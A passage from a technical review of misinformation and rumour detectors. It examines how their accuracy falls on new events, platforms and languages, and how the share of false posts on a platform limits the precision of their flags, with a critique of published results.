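Mu and colleagues conclude that detectors rely too much on the source post and neglect the context. Their ablation supports this only in part. Without the source post, the hierarchical transformer still reached 93.8% on newer Weibo-16 posts, so it could use the comments. Comments under false rumours often contain words such as "false" and "really?". But on newer Weibo-20 posts, its accuracy without the source post fell from 92.5% to 85.1%, so using comments did not prevent a decline over time.

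### Text, images and replies on a new event

UMGTN, Cheung and Lam's detector that combines text, images and propagation graphs, also did worse on new events in PHEME. It was 88.1% accurate on a random split and 78.0% accurate when tested on each event after training on the other four. Always answering "non-rumour" would be 66% accurate on the whole dataset, so UMGTN's lead over this baseline fell from 22 points to 12.

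| UMGTN on PHEME | Random split | Leave-one-event-out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.1% | 78.0% |
| Rumours found (recall) | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| Flagged posts that were rumours (precision) | 78.4% | 67.5% |

In Cheung and Lam's leave-one-event-out comparison, UMGTN did better than the three earlier detectors, which scored between 70.5% and 74.1%. Cheung and Lam tested the effect of removing modules only on the random split, so it is unclear whether the images, the replies or the text caused the drop on new events, or whether adding modalities helps there at all.

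Individual events can also differ widely from the 66% baseline. By Zhou and colleagues' count, non-rumours make up 78% of the Charlie Hebdo posts but only 47% of the Ottawa shooting posts. A detector that learns how common rumours are from four events could be badly wrong about the fifth.

### Learning about publishers

Wu and Hooi propose a remedy called Publisher Style Aggregation, or PSA. If events change but the accounts posting about them stay the same, a detector could learn which accounts to trust. PSA works in four steps:

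1. It collects all the available source posts by the same publisher.
2. It turns each word into an embedding and adds or averages the posts position by position.
3. It slides filters across the result to pick out short patterns, producing 300 numbers that describe the publisher's style.
4. It projects these numbers to the right length, adds them to the embedding of the post and classifies the sum.

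When the training and test posts came from different events, the best version of PSA was about 62% accurate on Twitter15, 65% on Twitter16 and 46% on PHEME. It beat the best of the eight detectors by 19.0, 20.6 and 2.9 points, respectively. Part of the gain comes from the simple word-count network to which Wu and Hooi added PSA. On Twitter15, that network alone was 6 points ahead of Bi-GCN, so PSA's use of the publisher's other posts accounts for about 13 of the 19 points.

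PSA relies on known publishers instead of known events. Wu and Hooi justify this by noting that, for most Twitter15 publishers, almost all posts have the same label. This makes the publisher a strong clue, but the dataset may exaggerate its strength. An account with only one post in the dataset can have only one label, and the accounts that supplied the ordinary news may be recognisable as a source. Wu and Hooi separated events but not publishers, so their results don't show how PSA would perform on unseen accounts.

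In the Harrow Lane example, account A might have no earlier posts in the data. PSA could then use only the bridge post itself, and an honest mistake by a trusted account could lead to a wrong prediction.

Zhang and colleagues' detector, FADE, trains one predictor normally and a second on the average embedding of each event, so that the second learns to predict the label from the event alone. FADE then subtracts a share of the second predictor's scores from the first's. EANN also tries to remove event information, but does so during training.

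| Event-separated accuracy, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 37.9% | 44.3% |
| PSA | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| FADE | 71.8% | 77.7% |

FADE's average scores obscure how much better it was at recognising ordinary news than at judging rumours. On Twitter15, its F1 was 92.1% for non-rumours but only 66.4% for true rumours and 63.7% for false ones. On the nine-event PHEME dataset with two classes, FADE scored 60%. Always choosing the larger class would score 63% on the whole dataset, although that class's share of the test events may differ.

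### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report higher scores on new events, but some of them make the task easier. Zhou and colleagues combined the language model Llama 3 with a smaller classifier and worked through PHEME's five events in chronological order. The system's accuracy on each new event ranged from 82.2% to 87.2%. However, they set aside 20% of each event's posts (about 416 for Charlie Hebdo) for training and validation, and the system selected some of these for people to label.

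This is closer to updating a detector while a story develops than to judging a story nobody has checked. It could still be useful if fact-checkers can label posts that quickly. The comparison with older detectors needs care because on the first event, Ferguson, the language model RoBERTa had an accuracy of 75.8% and an F1 of 86.3%, almost exactly what a program would get by giving every post the more common label.

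GAHR, the text-and-image detector from September 2026, reached 86.0% on an event-separated split of PHEME without using replies. That is 8 points above UMGTN's leave-one-event-out result. Some of the gap may come from the choice of test events, because the easiest and hardest PHEME events have very different mixes of labels.

Other papers use stricter tests too. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) trains on Weibo posts from 2010 to 2017, then validates and tests on posts from 2018. *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adds a test on 449 posts about a murder case that was not in the training data. Because these posts all concern one event, they give limited evidence of how well the detector would work on other new events.

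Random splits remain common. *RumorGuard*, from November 2026, uses them for all five of its datasets, and the accuracy it reports for Bi-GCN on Twitter15 is about twice the figure from event-separated splits. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) uses what it calls the standard setting for PHEME and Weibo rather than a strictly time-based one. Researchers have a practical reason to keep using the old splits, which make new results easier to compare with published ones.

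If researchers don't fine-tune a general language model on a dataset, the way they split the data can't leak test events into the model's training. In *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025), the one method that needed no fine-tuning was not significantly affected by changes of event or date, though its pretraining data could still have included the stories. *LiveFact* (2026) divides what was published about 737 events into three-day windows, so that researchers can test a model on the evidence available at each stage.

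Even without fine-tuning, accuracy can change from year to year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested two Gemma 3 vision-language models on 10,000 Fakeddit posts from each year between 2012 and 2019, with equal numbers in each class. Both models did substantially better on later years. Scores from one year predicted scores from a later year less well as the gap between the years grew. All the posts predate the models' August 2024 training cut-off, so the cut-off doesn't explain the change. However, Fakeddit takes its labels from forums, so later posts may have been easier to classify because the forums changed, not because false stories did.

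## Do they work on other topics, platforms and languages?

A new event on the same platform mostly brings new names and places. Moving a detector to another subject, site or language can change much more:

| What changes | Example | Possible effect on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Politics to celebrity gossip | Familiar words and groups of users disappear |
| Publisher | News agency to small websites | House style no longer predicts the label |
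| Platform | Twitter to Reddit | Edges and user data mean something else |
| Language | English to Chinese | The encoder may handle the new language badly |
| Share of false items | 50% to 63% | Accuracy and precision shift even if the detector is equally good |
| Meaning of "false" | Satire counts as fake, then doesn't | The same answer goes from right to wrong |

Several of these usually change together, as they did when classifiers trained on ISOT fell to near chance on LIAR. Definitions of misinformation vary even among experts. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) surveyed misinformation datasets and found that some explicitly include or exclude satire and propaganda.

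### Why a graph from one platform doesn't fit another

Suppose five people pass on the Harrow Lane story. On Twitter they might retweet it without adding words, and their profiles include follower counts. On Weibo they could add a comment to each repost. On Reddit they would more likely comment on one submission, and a graph of those comments shows who answered whom rather than who passed the story on. On WhatsApp, which encrypts messages end to end, an outside researcher would see no cascade unless participants shared their chats.

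Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, had to convert data from Reddit and Twitter into one format. They treated Reddit comments and Twitter posts as the same kind of node. Fakeddit's submissions have authors, but GossipCop's articles have no Twitter user as their source, so the researchers assigned all the GossipCop articles to a single imaginary user.

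Their detector also learns an embedding for each user from past interactions. This doesn't help with users it has never seen, and on a different platform every user would be new. Even within one platform, such users made up 27% of all users in Fakeddit and 19% in GossipCop under a chronological split. Using features from similar known users raised macro F1 by about 9–10% for users with no history.

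Cascade size also varies, both with the platform and with how researchers collected the data. *Less is More* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2024) lists an average of 52 posts per story for a general Twitter dataset and 1,015 for a Twitter dataset about COVID-19. On Weibo, the general dataset has the higher average, with 420 posts per story compared with 67 in the COVID-19 dataset. A graph network that has learned to use cascade size as a clue could fail when moved from any of these datasets to another.

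### Six kinds of change in one benchmark

Verhoeven and colleagues built the misinfo-general dataset to measure different kinds of change separately. It contains 4.2 million English-language articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. Each article's label comes from its publisher's rating on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The researchers trained a text classifier based on DeBERTa, with most of the language model's weights frozen.

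They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The invented detector with 80% accuracy from the start of this report would have an MCC of 0.58. The published scores are:

| Held out for testing | MCC on familiar data | MCC on held-out data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random articles | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
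| One event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The lack of a drop on COVID-19 is not directly comparable with the large drops on new events in Twitter15. In misinfo-general, the same publishers wrote about COVID-19 and other subjects, so the classifier could still use their style. Verhoeven and colleagues also suggest that established publishers covered the pandemic much as they had covered earlier news.

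Political leaning mattered most. Most unreliable publishers in the dataset lean right, so holding out right-leaning publishers leaves fewer unreliable examples to train on, which may explain part of the drop on those publishers. The drop on questionable sources probably occurs because these sites imitate reliable news, whereas conspiracy sites tend to cover subjects of their own.

Training on a varied set of publishers made the classifier more robust. When the researchers trained it on only the most prolific publisher in each class, the loss on unfamiliar publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5, even though the training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles. Classifiers trained on datasets such as GossipCop, whose real stories all come from one site, may therefore do worse on other publishers.

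The benchmark labels publishers rather than individual claims. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles, sampled across types of publisher, and judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible. Twenty-six of the 30 came from publishers labelled unreliable, but many other articles from those publishers seemed acceptable on their own. The performance losses are therefore better evidence of how well the methods recognise unreliable publishers than of how well they recognise false stories.

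General language models did better than the trained classifier on a sample of 28,000 articles. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an MCC of 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the classifier. Their reasoning often mentioned the reputations of people and outlets quoted in the articles, so prior knowledge probably helped.

### Urdu and English datasets

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) tested transfer between two Urdu datasets and between two English ones. The classifier, XLM-RoBERTa, had been pretrained on text in 100 languages, but Haroon did not test transfer between Urdu and English by training it on fake news in one language and testing it in the other.

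| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Test data | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu) | 92.9% | Notri-Fact | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu) | 95.3% | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English) | 98.8% | ISOT | 50.0% |
| ISOT (English) | 100.0% | WELFake | 50.1% |

Training used no labels from the test datasets. In the first transfer, the classifier labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although only 6,711 were.

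Haroon attributes this collapse to article length. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and real ones 35, while both classes in Notri-Fact average about 160–170. A classifier that had learned to treat long articles as fake would therefore classify almost everything in Notri-Fact as fake. A classifier trained on Notri-Fact could not rely on length in this way, which could explain why transfer in the opposite direction worked much better.

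Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words lowered the classifier's F1 on that dataset only from 0.929 to 0.922, so length can't be the only clue it used there. But a clue that matters little on familiar data can dominate on new data. By Haroon's figures, a typical Notri-Fact article is longer than about nine in ten Ax-to-Grind articles, so the classifier had few examples of that length, and most of them were probably fake. Haroon did not test this explanation directly by repeating the transfer with shortened articles.

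The paper also reports a "macro F1" of 0.005 for the collapse and treats it as evidence of a shortcut, on the grounds that ordinary failure would give about 0.50. But always answering "fake" on a balanced dataset gives a macro F1 of about 0.33, and 0.005 matches the F1 for the real class alone. The count of predictions still shows that the collapse happened.

For a classifier trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT, Haroon reports an F1 of 0.006 and again describes a collapse into one class, but doesn't give the counts. Article length is a less likely cause here, because the classifier reads only the first 256 word fragments and articles in both datasets average more than twice that. Reversed labels in one dataset could also produce an F1 this close to zero, so the result needs checking before anyone treats it as a second case of the same failure.

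### Splitting the propagation graph

One remedy is to separate clues that should work anywhere from those tied to the training data. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, in *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement*, do this with a detector called CSDA, which uses the text of posts and the links between them but no images. The 2026 version works as follows:

1. A graph network gives every post and every link a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be useful across domains.
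2. The scores divide the graph in two. A reply with features (1, 2) and a score of 0.8 contributes (0.8, 1.6) to the "invariant" part and (0.2, 0.4) to the "biased" part.
3. Separate encoders turn the two parts into two embeddings.
4. One classifier learns to predict the label from the invariant embedding. An extra loss pulls together the invariant embeddings of stories with the same label.
5. A second classifier learns from the biased embedding, which the training procedure swaps between stories together with its label. This encourages the biased part to absorb clues specific to the training data.
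6. After training, CSDA uses only the invariant part.

Gong and colleagues trained CSDA on general stories from Twitter or Weibo and tested it on other datasets without using any labels from them. Bi-GCN's scores are the baseline. In the 2024 version of the paper, CSDA without the split scored exactly the same as Bi-GCN on the two transfers tested.

| Training data | Test data | Majority baseline | Bi-GCN | Best other model | CSDA |
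|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter, COVID-19 | 63% | 46.8% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| Twitter | Weibo, COVID-19 | 63% | 56.9% | 67.2% | 70.1% |
| Twitter | PHEME | 63–66% | 38.5% | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| Weibo | Twitter, COVID-19 | 63% | 61.6% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| Weibo | Weibo, COVID-19 | 63% | 61.2% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Weibo | PHEME | 63–66% | 54.5% | 62.6% | 67.1% |

CSDA beats Bi-GCN by 8 to 25 points, but Bi-GCN scores below the majority baseline (always guessing the most common label) every time. Compared with that baseline, CSDA is 7 to 11 points better on the COVID-19 data. On PHEME, it is slightly better after training on Weibo and worse after training on Twitter, though the PHEME baseline depends on which version of the dataset the researchers used.

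Its lead over the best competing model ranges from 0.4 to 7.6 points. The paper calls its gains of 1.23–12.23% "absolute", but they are relative. It also describes the one-point lead in the first row as statistically significant, but an ordinary unpaired test would not support that, given standard deviations of 3.2 and 4.2 points over five runs.

Comparing rows with the same test data gives a rough idea of how changing platform and language affects scores. On the Weibo COVID-19 stories, CSDA scores 4.0 points lower after training on English tweets than after training on Weibo posts. On the Twitter COVID-19 stories, it scores 1.6 points lower after training on Weibo posts than after training on tweets. Bi-GCN scores 14.8 points higher on the Twitter stories after training on Weibo, perhaps because the Weibo dataset has four times as many stories. These comparisons can't separate the effect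 of platform from that of language, since both change at once.

Labels from the new topic improve accuracy considerably. With 80 labelled COVID-19 stories, CSDA reaches 77.2% on Twitter and 92.2% on Weibo. These figures probably belong to an earlier design, because they also appear in the 2024 paper that describes it. Without the 80 labels, the earlier design's accuracy was 72.5% on Twitter and 74.2% on Weibo.

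CSDA still has trouble with cascades shaped differently from those it was trained on. Gong and colleagues found that models trained on narrow cascades about four levels deep did badly on wide ones about two levels deep, which were common in COVID-19 misinformation. CSDA also trains on one platform at a time, so the part it treats as "invariant" may not carry over to another platform.

The label on the paper's main example is also doubtful. The post reports that the World Health Organization had confirmed COVID-19 to be deadlier than seasonal flu but less transmissible. It is labelled fake, and CSDA predicts the same, but the organisation's director-general said much the same thing in March 2020. The published excerpt is cut short, so any false claim may be in the missing part.

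### Aligning features from different events

*Enhancing Fake News Detection in Social Media via Label Propagation* (Zhao, Nakashima and colleagues, 2024) applies a domain generalisation loss to the embeddings in a detector that uses text and images. The detector's graph links posts with similar content, as GLPN-LLM's does, and contains no reposts or replies.

One method divides the training events into two groups. The detector learns to classify posts from the first group, while the second stands in for future events. For each class, real and fake, the loss includes the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings. If fake posts average (0.2, 0.6) in one group and (0.5, 0.2) in the other, the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Training lowers the sum of the two squared distances along with the classification error, which penalizes embeddings that differ greatly from event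 to event.

| Dataset | Test events | Accuracy without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaEval Twitter | New | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| PHEME | New | 83.3% | 84.7% |
| Weibo | Random split | 84.2% | 84.5% |

The method uses labels from both groups of training events but none from the test events. The gains are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.9 points over five runs. But the comparison may understate the benefit, because the version with the loss learned to classify from only the first group, while the version without it used all the training posts. Matching averages is also a weak requirement, because two sets of embeddings can have the same average and still be spread very differently.

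### Updating a graph model without erasing what it learned

When labels for a new topic are available, researchers can continue training a detector on them. Han and colleagues tried this with their text-free graph network, using political stories from PolitiFact and celebrity stories from GossipCop. A network trained on either dataset did poorly on the other. Further training on the second dataset fixed this but made the network worse on the first, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

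They tested two remedies from continual learning. Gradient episodic memory keeps 100 to 300 old stories and blocks any update that would raise the loss on them. Elastic weight consolidation keeps the network's important weights close to their old values by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value after training on the first dataset, θᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ estimates how much the first task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, moving a weight 0.1 away from θᵢ* adds a penalty of 0.1 if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.01 if Fᵢ is 1.

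| Training | λ | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset only, tested on itself | | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| PolitiFact, then GossipCop | 1 | 66.5% | 78.4% |
| PolitiFact, then GossipCop | 100,000 | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| GossipCop, then PolitiFact | 1 | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| GossipCop, then PolitiFact | 10,000 | 71.8% | 78.6% |

A stronger penalty preserved more of the performance on the first task, but no setting in the table matched the networks trained on one dataset. Gradient episodic memory generally did better. Han and colleagues show its results, and the scores without either method, only in charts.

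Both methods used labels for 75% of the new dataset, which for GossipCop means thousands of stories. They update a detector after fact-checkers have labelled those stories. Both datasets consist of English-language stories spread on Twitter, so the experiment changes the topic but not the platform or the language.

### The missing cross-platform test

None of these experiments trains a detector on text, images and a propagation graph from one platform and tests it on another. CSDA is tested across platforms but does not use images. Zhao and colleagues use images but no propagation data, and they train and test within each dataset separately, as Hu and colleagues do with GLPN-LLM. MFAN, UMGTN, VGA, ISMAF and DTN combine all three inputs, but their results also come from training and testing within a single dataset.

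A fair test would need the same claims on two platforms, labelled by the same fact-checkers, with both images and propagation data. FineFake covers eight platforms but has social context for only some items.

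## What would a reported accuracy mean on a working platform?

Even if a detector worked equally well everywhere, the reliability of its flags would still depend on prevalence, the share of posts that are false. Most test sets contain a much larger share of false posts than a platform does.

### The same detector at different prevalences

Suppose a detector catches 90% of false posts and clears 95% of true ones. On a balanced test set, its accuracy is 92.5%. If 1% of posts on a platform are false, 10,000 posts include 100 false ones and 9,900 true ones. The detector flags 90 of the false posts and 495 of the true ones, so 90 of its 585 flags are right, a precision of about 15%.

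Bayes' rule gives the precision for any prevalence π:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here r is the recall and f is the share of true posts wrongly flagged. The rule is simpler with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that a post is false by r/f, which is 0.90/0.05 = 18 in this example. At 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99. At 16.7%, about the share of false URLs in Monti and colleagues' Twitter data, they rise from 1:5 to 18:5.

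| Prevalence | Correct flags in 10,000 posts | Wrong flags | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| 16.7% | 1,500 | 417 | 78% | 94.2% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.33% | 30 | 498 | 6% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

Accuracy rises slightly while precision collapses, because this detector is better at clearing true posts than at catching false ones.

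The problem remains even with near-perfect test scores. The best linear classifier in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* made 24 false alarms and missed 44 fake articles among 7,766 ISOT test articles, an accuracy of 99.1%. If 1% of the articles on a platform were fake, the same error rates would make more than a third of its flags wrong. The error rates would probably be higher on a platform, as they were when the classifier was tested on new topics.

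### How common is false content?

The most recent large measurement is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), by a group of European fact-checkers and researchers. Fact-checkers judged samples of posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They counted a post as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a "verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm", whatever the author's intent.

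The percentages cover only part of what is on the platforms. The researchers searched for about 100 keywords per language on health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, and the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. They then compared false posts only with credible and unverifiable ones, leaving out entertainment, abuse and posts that supported a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood. They also sampled in proportion to views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. False posts would probably make up a smaller share of the input to a detector that scanned every upload.

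Prevalence estimates depend heavily on the choice of keywords. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the project's first samples, from spring 2025. Their estimate for TikTok was 20.1%, with a 95% interval of 17.9–22.6% from sampling alone. Allowing for different keywords and for fact-checkers' errors widened the interval to 14.8–26.9%.

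They also found large differences between languages. On TikTok, misinformation made up 43.1% of the French sample but only 7.6% of the Polish one. The detector described above would have 93% precision on the French sample and 60% on the Polish one. Some of the difference in prevalence may come from the separate teams of fact-checkers in each country.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures, based on data on all active US adults on the two platforms. The researchers counted content from untrustworthy sources rather than false posts. A source qualified only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), an account by a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. The count therefore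 included accurate posts from these sources and left out false posts from sources that nobody had caught.

Fake items were a small minority in two live detection systems. *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* (2022) describes a stream with about 300 real items for each fake one. *Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework* (2021) reports that experts labelled nine months of posts from an online detection system and found 217 fake and 3,353 real.

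| Source | What counted as false | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Feedback, October 2025 | Posts with a false or misleading claim that could cause harm | Credible and unverifiable posts on risky topics, weighted by views | TikTok 25.0%, Facebook 14.9%, YouTube 12.3%, X 10.6%, Instagram 7.7%, LinkedIn 1.0% |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, 2020 | Anything from a source caught at least twice | What the median US user saw | Facebook 1.1%, Instagram 0.1% |
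| *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* | Items labelled fake | One week of a live news stream | About 0.3% |
| *Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework* | Posts that experts labelled fake | Suspicious posts with text and an image | 6.1% |

The two Facebook figures differ in country, year, definition and comparison group, so they don't contradict each other. A median also doesn't show how unevenly exposure is distributed. In the US data, 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources.

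The last row shows that prevalence also depends on which posts the larger system sends to the detector. If it receives only suspicious posts, a higher proportion of them will be fake, which helps precision. But the real posts that reach it tend to look like fake ones, so it will wrongly flag a larger share of them.

### Choosing a cut-off

This invented example shows what a detector gains and loses as its cut-off rises, for 10,000 posts of which 100 are false:

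| Cut-off | False posts caught | False posts missed | True posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| Very high | 30 | 70 | 5 | 86% |

If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, it silences five people who told the truth, even with the very high cut-off. A warning label does less damage because readers can still see the post, but frequent mistakes could make them distrust labels in general. If the flags only go to a fact-checker, a wrong one wastes some of their time. With the high cut-off, a team would review 110 posts and find 60 false ones, whereas 110 posts picked at random would contain about one false post.

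A simple rule connects these costs to the cut-off. Let M be the harm of leaving a false post alone and W the harm of acting against a true one. For a post with probability p of being false, leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Acting is better when

p > W / (W + M)

The cut-off should be 0.9 if wrongly removing a post is nine times as harmful as missing a false one, 0.5 if wrongly labelling a post is just as harmful as missing a false one, and 0.1 if a wasted review is only a ninth as harmful.

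The rule works only if p is a correct probability for the platform. The detector gave the Harrow Lane post a 0.83 probability of being fake, or odds of 4.9 to 1. If the detector was trained on balanced data and its probabilities were correct for that data, then on a platform where 1% of posts are fake, the odds would be 99 times lower and the probability would be about 5%, which is below all three cut-offs. Poorly placed cut-offs also lowered the ISOT classifiers' scores on new topics.

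M is also hard to estimate. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from some volunteers' feeds. This cut the volunteers' exposure to these sources by about 70% but had no measurable effect on their beliefs or attitudes. However, the experiment lasted only three months, and Meta was already limiting falsehoods for all users.

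### Ordering a fact-checker's queue

A ranked queue avoids part of the problem, because correcting for prevalence multiplies every post's odds by the same number and leaves the order unchanged. Fact-checkers can start at the top and stop when they run out of time, so the relevant measure is precision among the first k posts, where k is the number they have time to check.

In the Leiden University master's thesis *Content-agnostic cascade-wise ranking of Fake News on Online Social Media*, Toussaint (2022) tested a ranking of single Twitter cascades that used no text. Toussaint trained on 29,700 FakeNewsNet cascades and kept all cascades about the same story on the same side of each split.

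Toussaint compared the graph network of Monti and colleagues with a random forest that used hand-crafted features, such as the average age of the accounts in a cascade and measures of how they were connected. The graph network had an AUC of 70% with its original settings and 73% after tuning. The random forest reached 79%, and 80% without the connection measures, so information about how the accounts were connected added nothing on this dataset.

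Wrong labels may have limited both models' performance. FakeNewsNet gives a tweet the label of the story it mentions, even if the tweet denies the story. Toussaint found that 24% of the cascades in a small random sample had the wrong label, and every mistake was a true post labelled fake.

For a more realistic test, Toussaint turned to MuMiN, a multilingual collection of fact-checked tweets. Only 139 of its 3,077 usable cascades were true, so Toussaint combined these with 89 randomly chosen fake ones to match the class balance of FakeNewsNet. The results were:

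| | FakeNewsNet | MuMiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, AUC | 79% | 64% |
| Tuned graph network, AUC | 73% | 59% |
| Random forest, fake cascades in the top 50 | 80% | 55% |
| Random order, fake cascades in the top 50 | 40% | 40% |

On MuMiN, the forest's top 50 contained about eight more fake cascades than a random order would on average. That count typically varies by about three by chance, so the gain is probably real, although Toussaint tried four models and the other three barely beat a random order in the top 50.

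The thesis calls random ordering the current practice, but it explains that fact-checkers either review posts that users have flagged or search for false claims themselves. A field test would need to compare the ranking with those methods.

The share of fake posts in a platform's top 50 would also be well below 55%. The MuMiN top 50 contained 31% of the fake cascades and 16% of the true ones. If those rates held at 1% prevalence, only about 2% of the posts in the same top portion of the queue would be fake. That is still twice the share in a random selection, but a fact-checker would have to read about 50 posts to find one fake.

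### What is known about detectors in use

The closest thing to a live trial is the one-week test in *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection*. The paper's text classifier, M3FEND, runs in a system that handles millions of news items a day. If a detector there correctly classified 95% of real items, it would wrongly flag about 50,000 of every million real items.

The researchers therefore measured the part of the ROC curve where the detector flags fewer than 10% of real items. M3FEND scored 5.5% higher on this measure than the baseline, the RoBERTa language model, and 4.5% higher on F1. These are relative gains, and company rules prevented the researchers from publishing the actual scores. The 10% limit is still loose, since with 300 real items for each fake one it allows up to 30 wrong flags per fake item.

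The trial also shows that better test scores don't guarantee better results in use. EDDFN, an earlier detector, had outscored the same kind of RoBERTa classifier on a Chinese test set covering nine subjects, with an F1 of 0.892 against 0.880. On the live stream, EDDFN's F1 was 3.3% lower than RoBERTa's.

Facebook's researchers have published a comparison that bears directly on combining text, images and spread. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020), in *TIES*, describe a "production ready" model that reads the sequence of likes, comments, shares and other reactions to a post, together with embeddings of the users involved. They tested it on a dataset of 130,000 posts, about 10% of them misinformation. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1:

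| Input | Difference from text and images alone |
|---|---|
| Reactions alone | −0.099 to −0.115 |
| Text, images and reactions | +0.039 to +0.047 |

Reactions were therefore less informative than content but did add some information. The ranges cover three versions of the model, and the one that ignored the order of the reactions did about as well as the other two when combined with content. Noorshams and colleagues give no absolute scores for this test, and they note that their sample does not reflect the real mix of posts on Facebook. We therefore can't tell from their results how many of the model's flags would be correct in use.

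Meta has also used software for the easier task of recognising copies of claims that people have already checked. UTS reports that Meta's partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and that matching software applied such verdicts to about 180 million pieces of content over the year. This approach needs a human verdict first, so it can't judge a new story. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, which cut off the supply of new verdicts there.

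Twitter's purchase of the London start-up Fabula AI in 2019 is evidence of interest in propagation-based detection, but not of how well it works. Three of Fabula's four founders had co-written the study by Monti and colleagues. Imperial College London's *Twitter buys AI startup founded by Imperial academic to tackle fake news* links the purchase to fake news, but Twitter's own announcement doesn't mention it. The announcement describes Fabula's work as detecting "network manipulation" and gives the first goal as improving "the health of the conversation", with spam and abuse to follow. It contains no accuracy figure and no promise to use the published detector.

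### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

- What share of the test items were false, and what would the precision be at the prevalence of the platform in question?
- How far does the detector beat a program that always picks the larger class, and does its accuracy hide a low recall, as on GossipCop?
- Did the researchers split the data at random, by event or by date?
- Did they remove duplicates and look for easy clues? Thibault and colleagues found that the 40 most common words, or the date alone, predicted the labels in Twitter15 and Twitter16 suspiciously well.
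- How does the model score with text alone, with images alone, and with the propagation graph's edges removed?
- How many times did the researchers train it, and is its lead larger than chance would explain? In the ISOT audit, the top two classifiers differed on only 19 test articles, with one right on 11 and the other on 8.
- Did they test it on data from another source? Toussaint's random forest lost 15 points of AUC that way.
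- How old was each post when the detector judged it? Toussaint left out tweets with fewer than seven retweets, and Monti and colleagues' network needed hours of spread to do its best.
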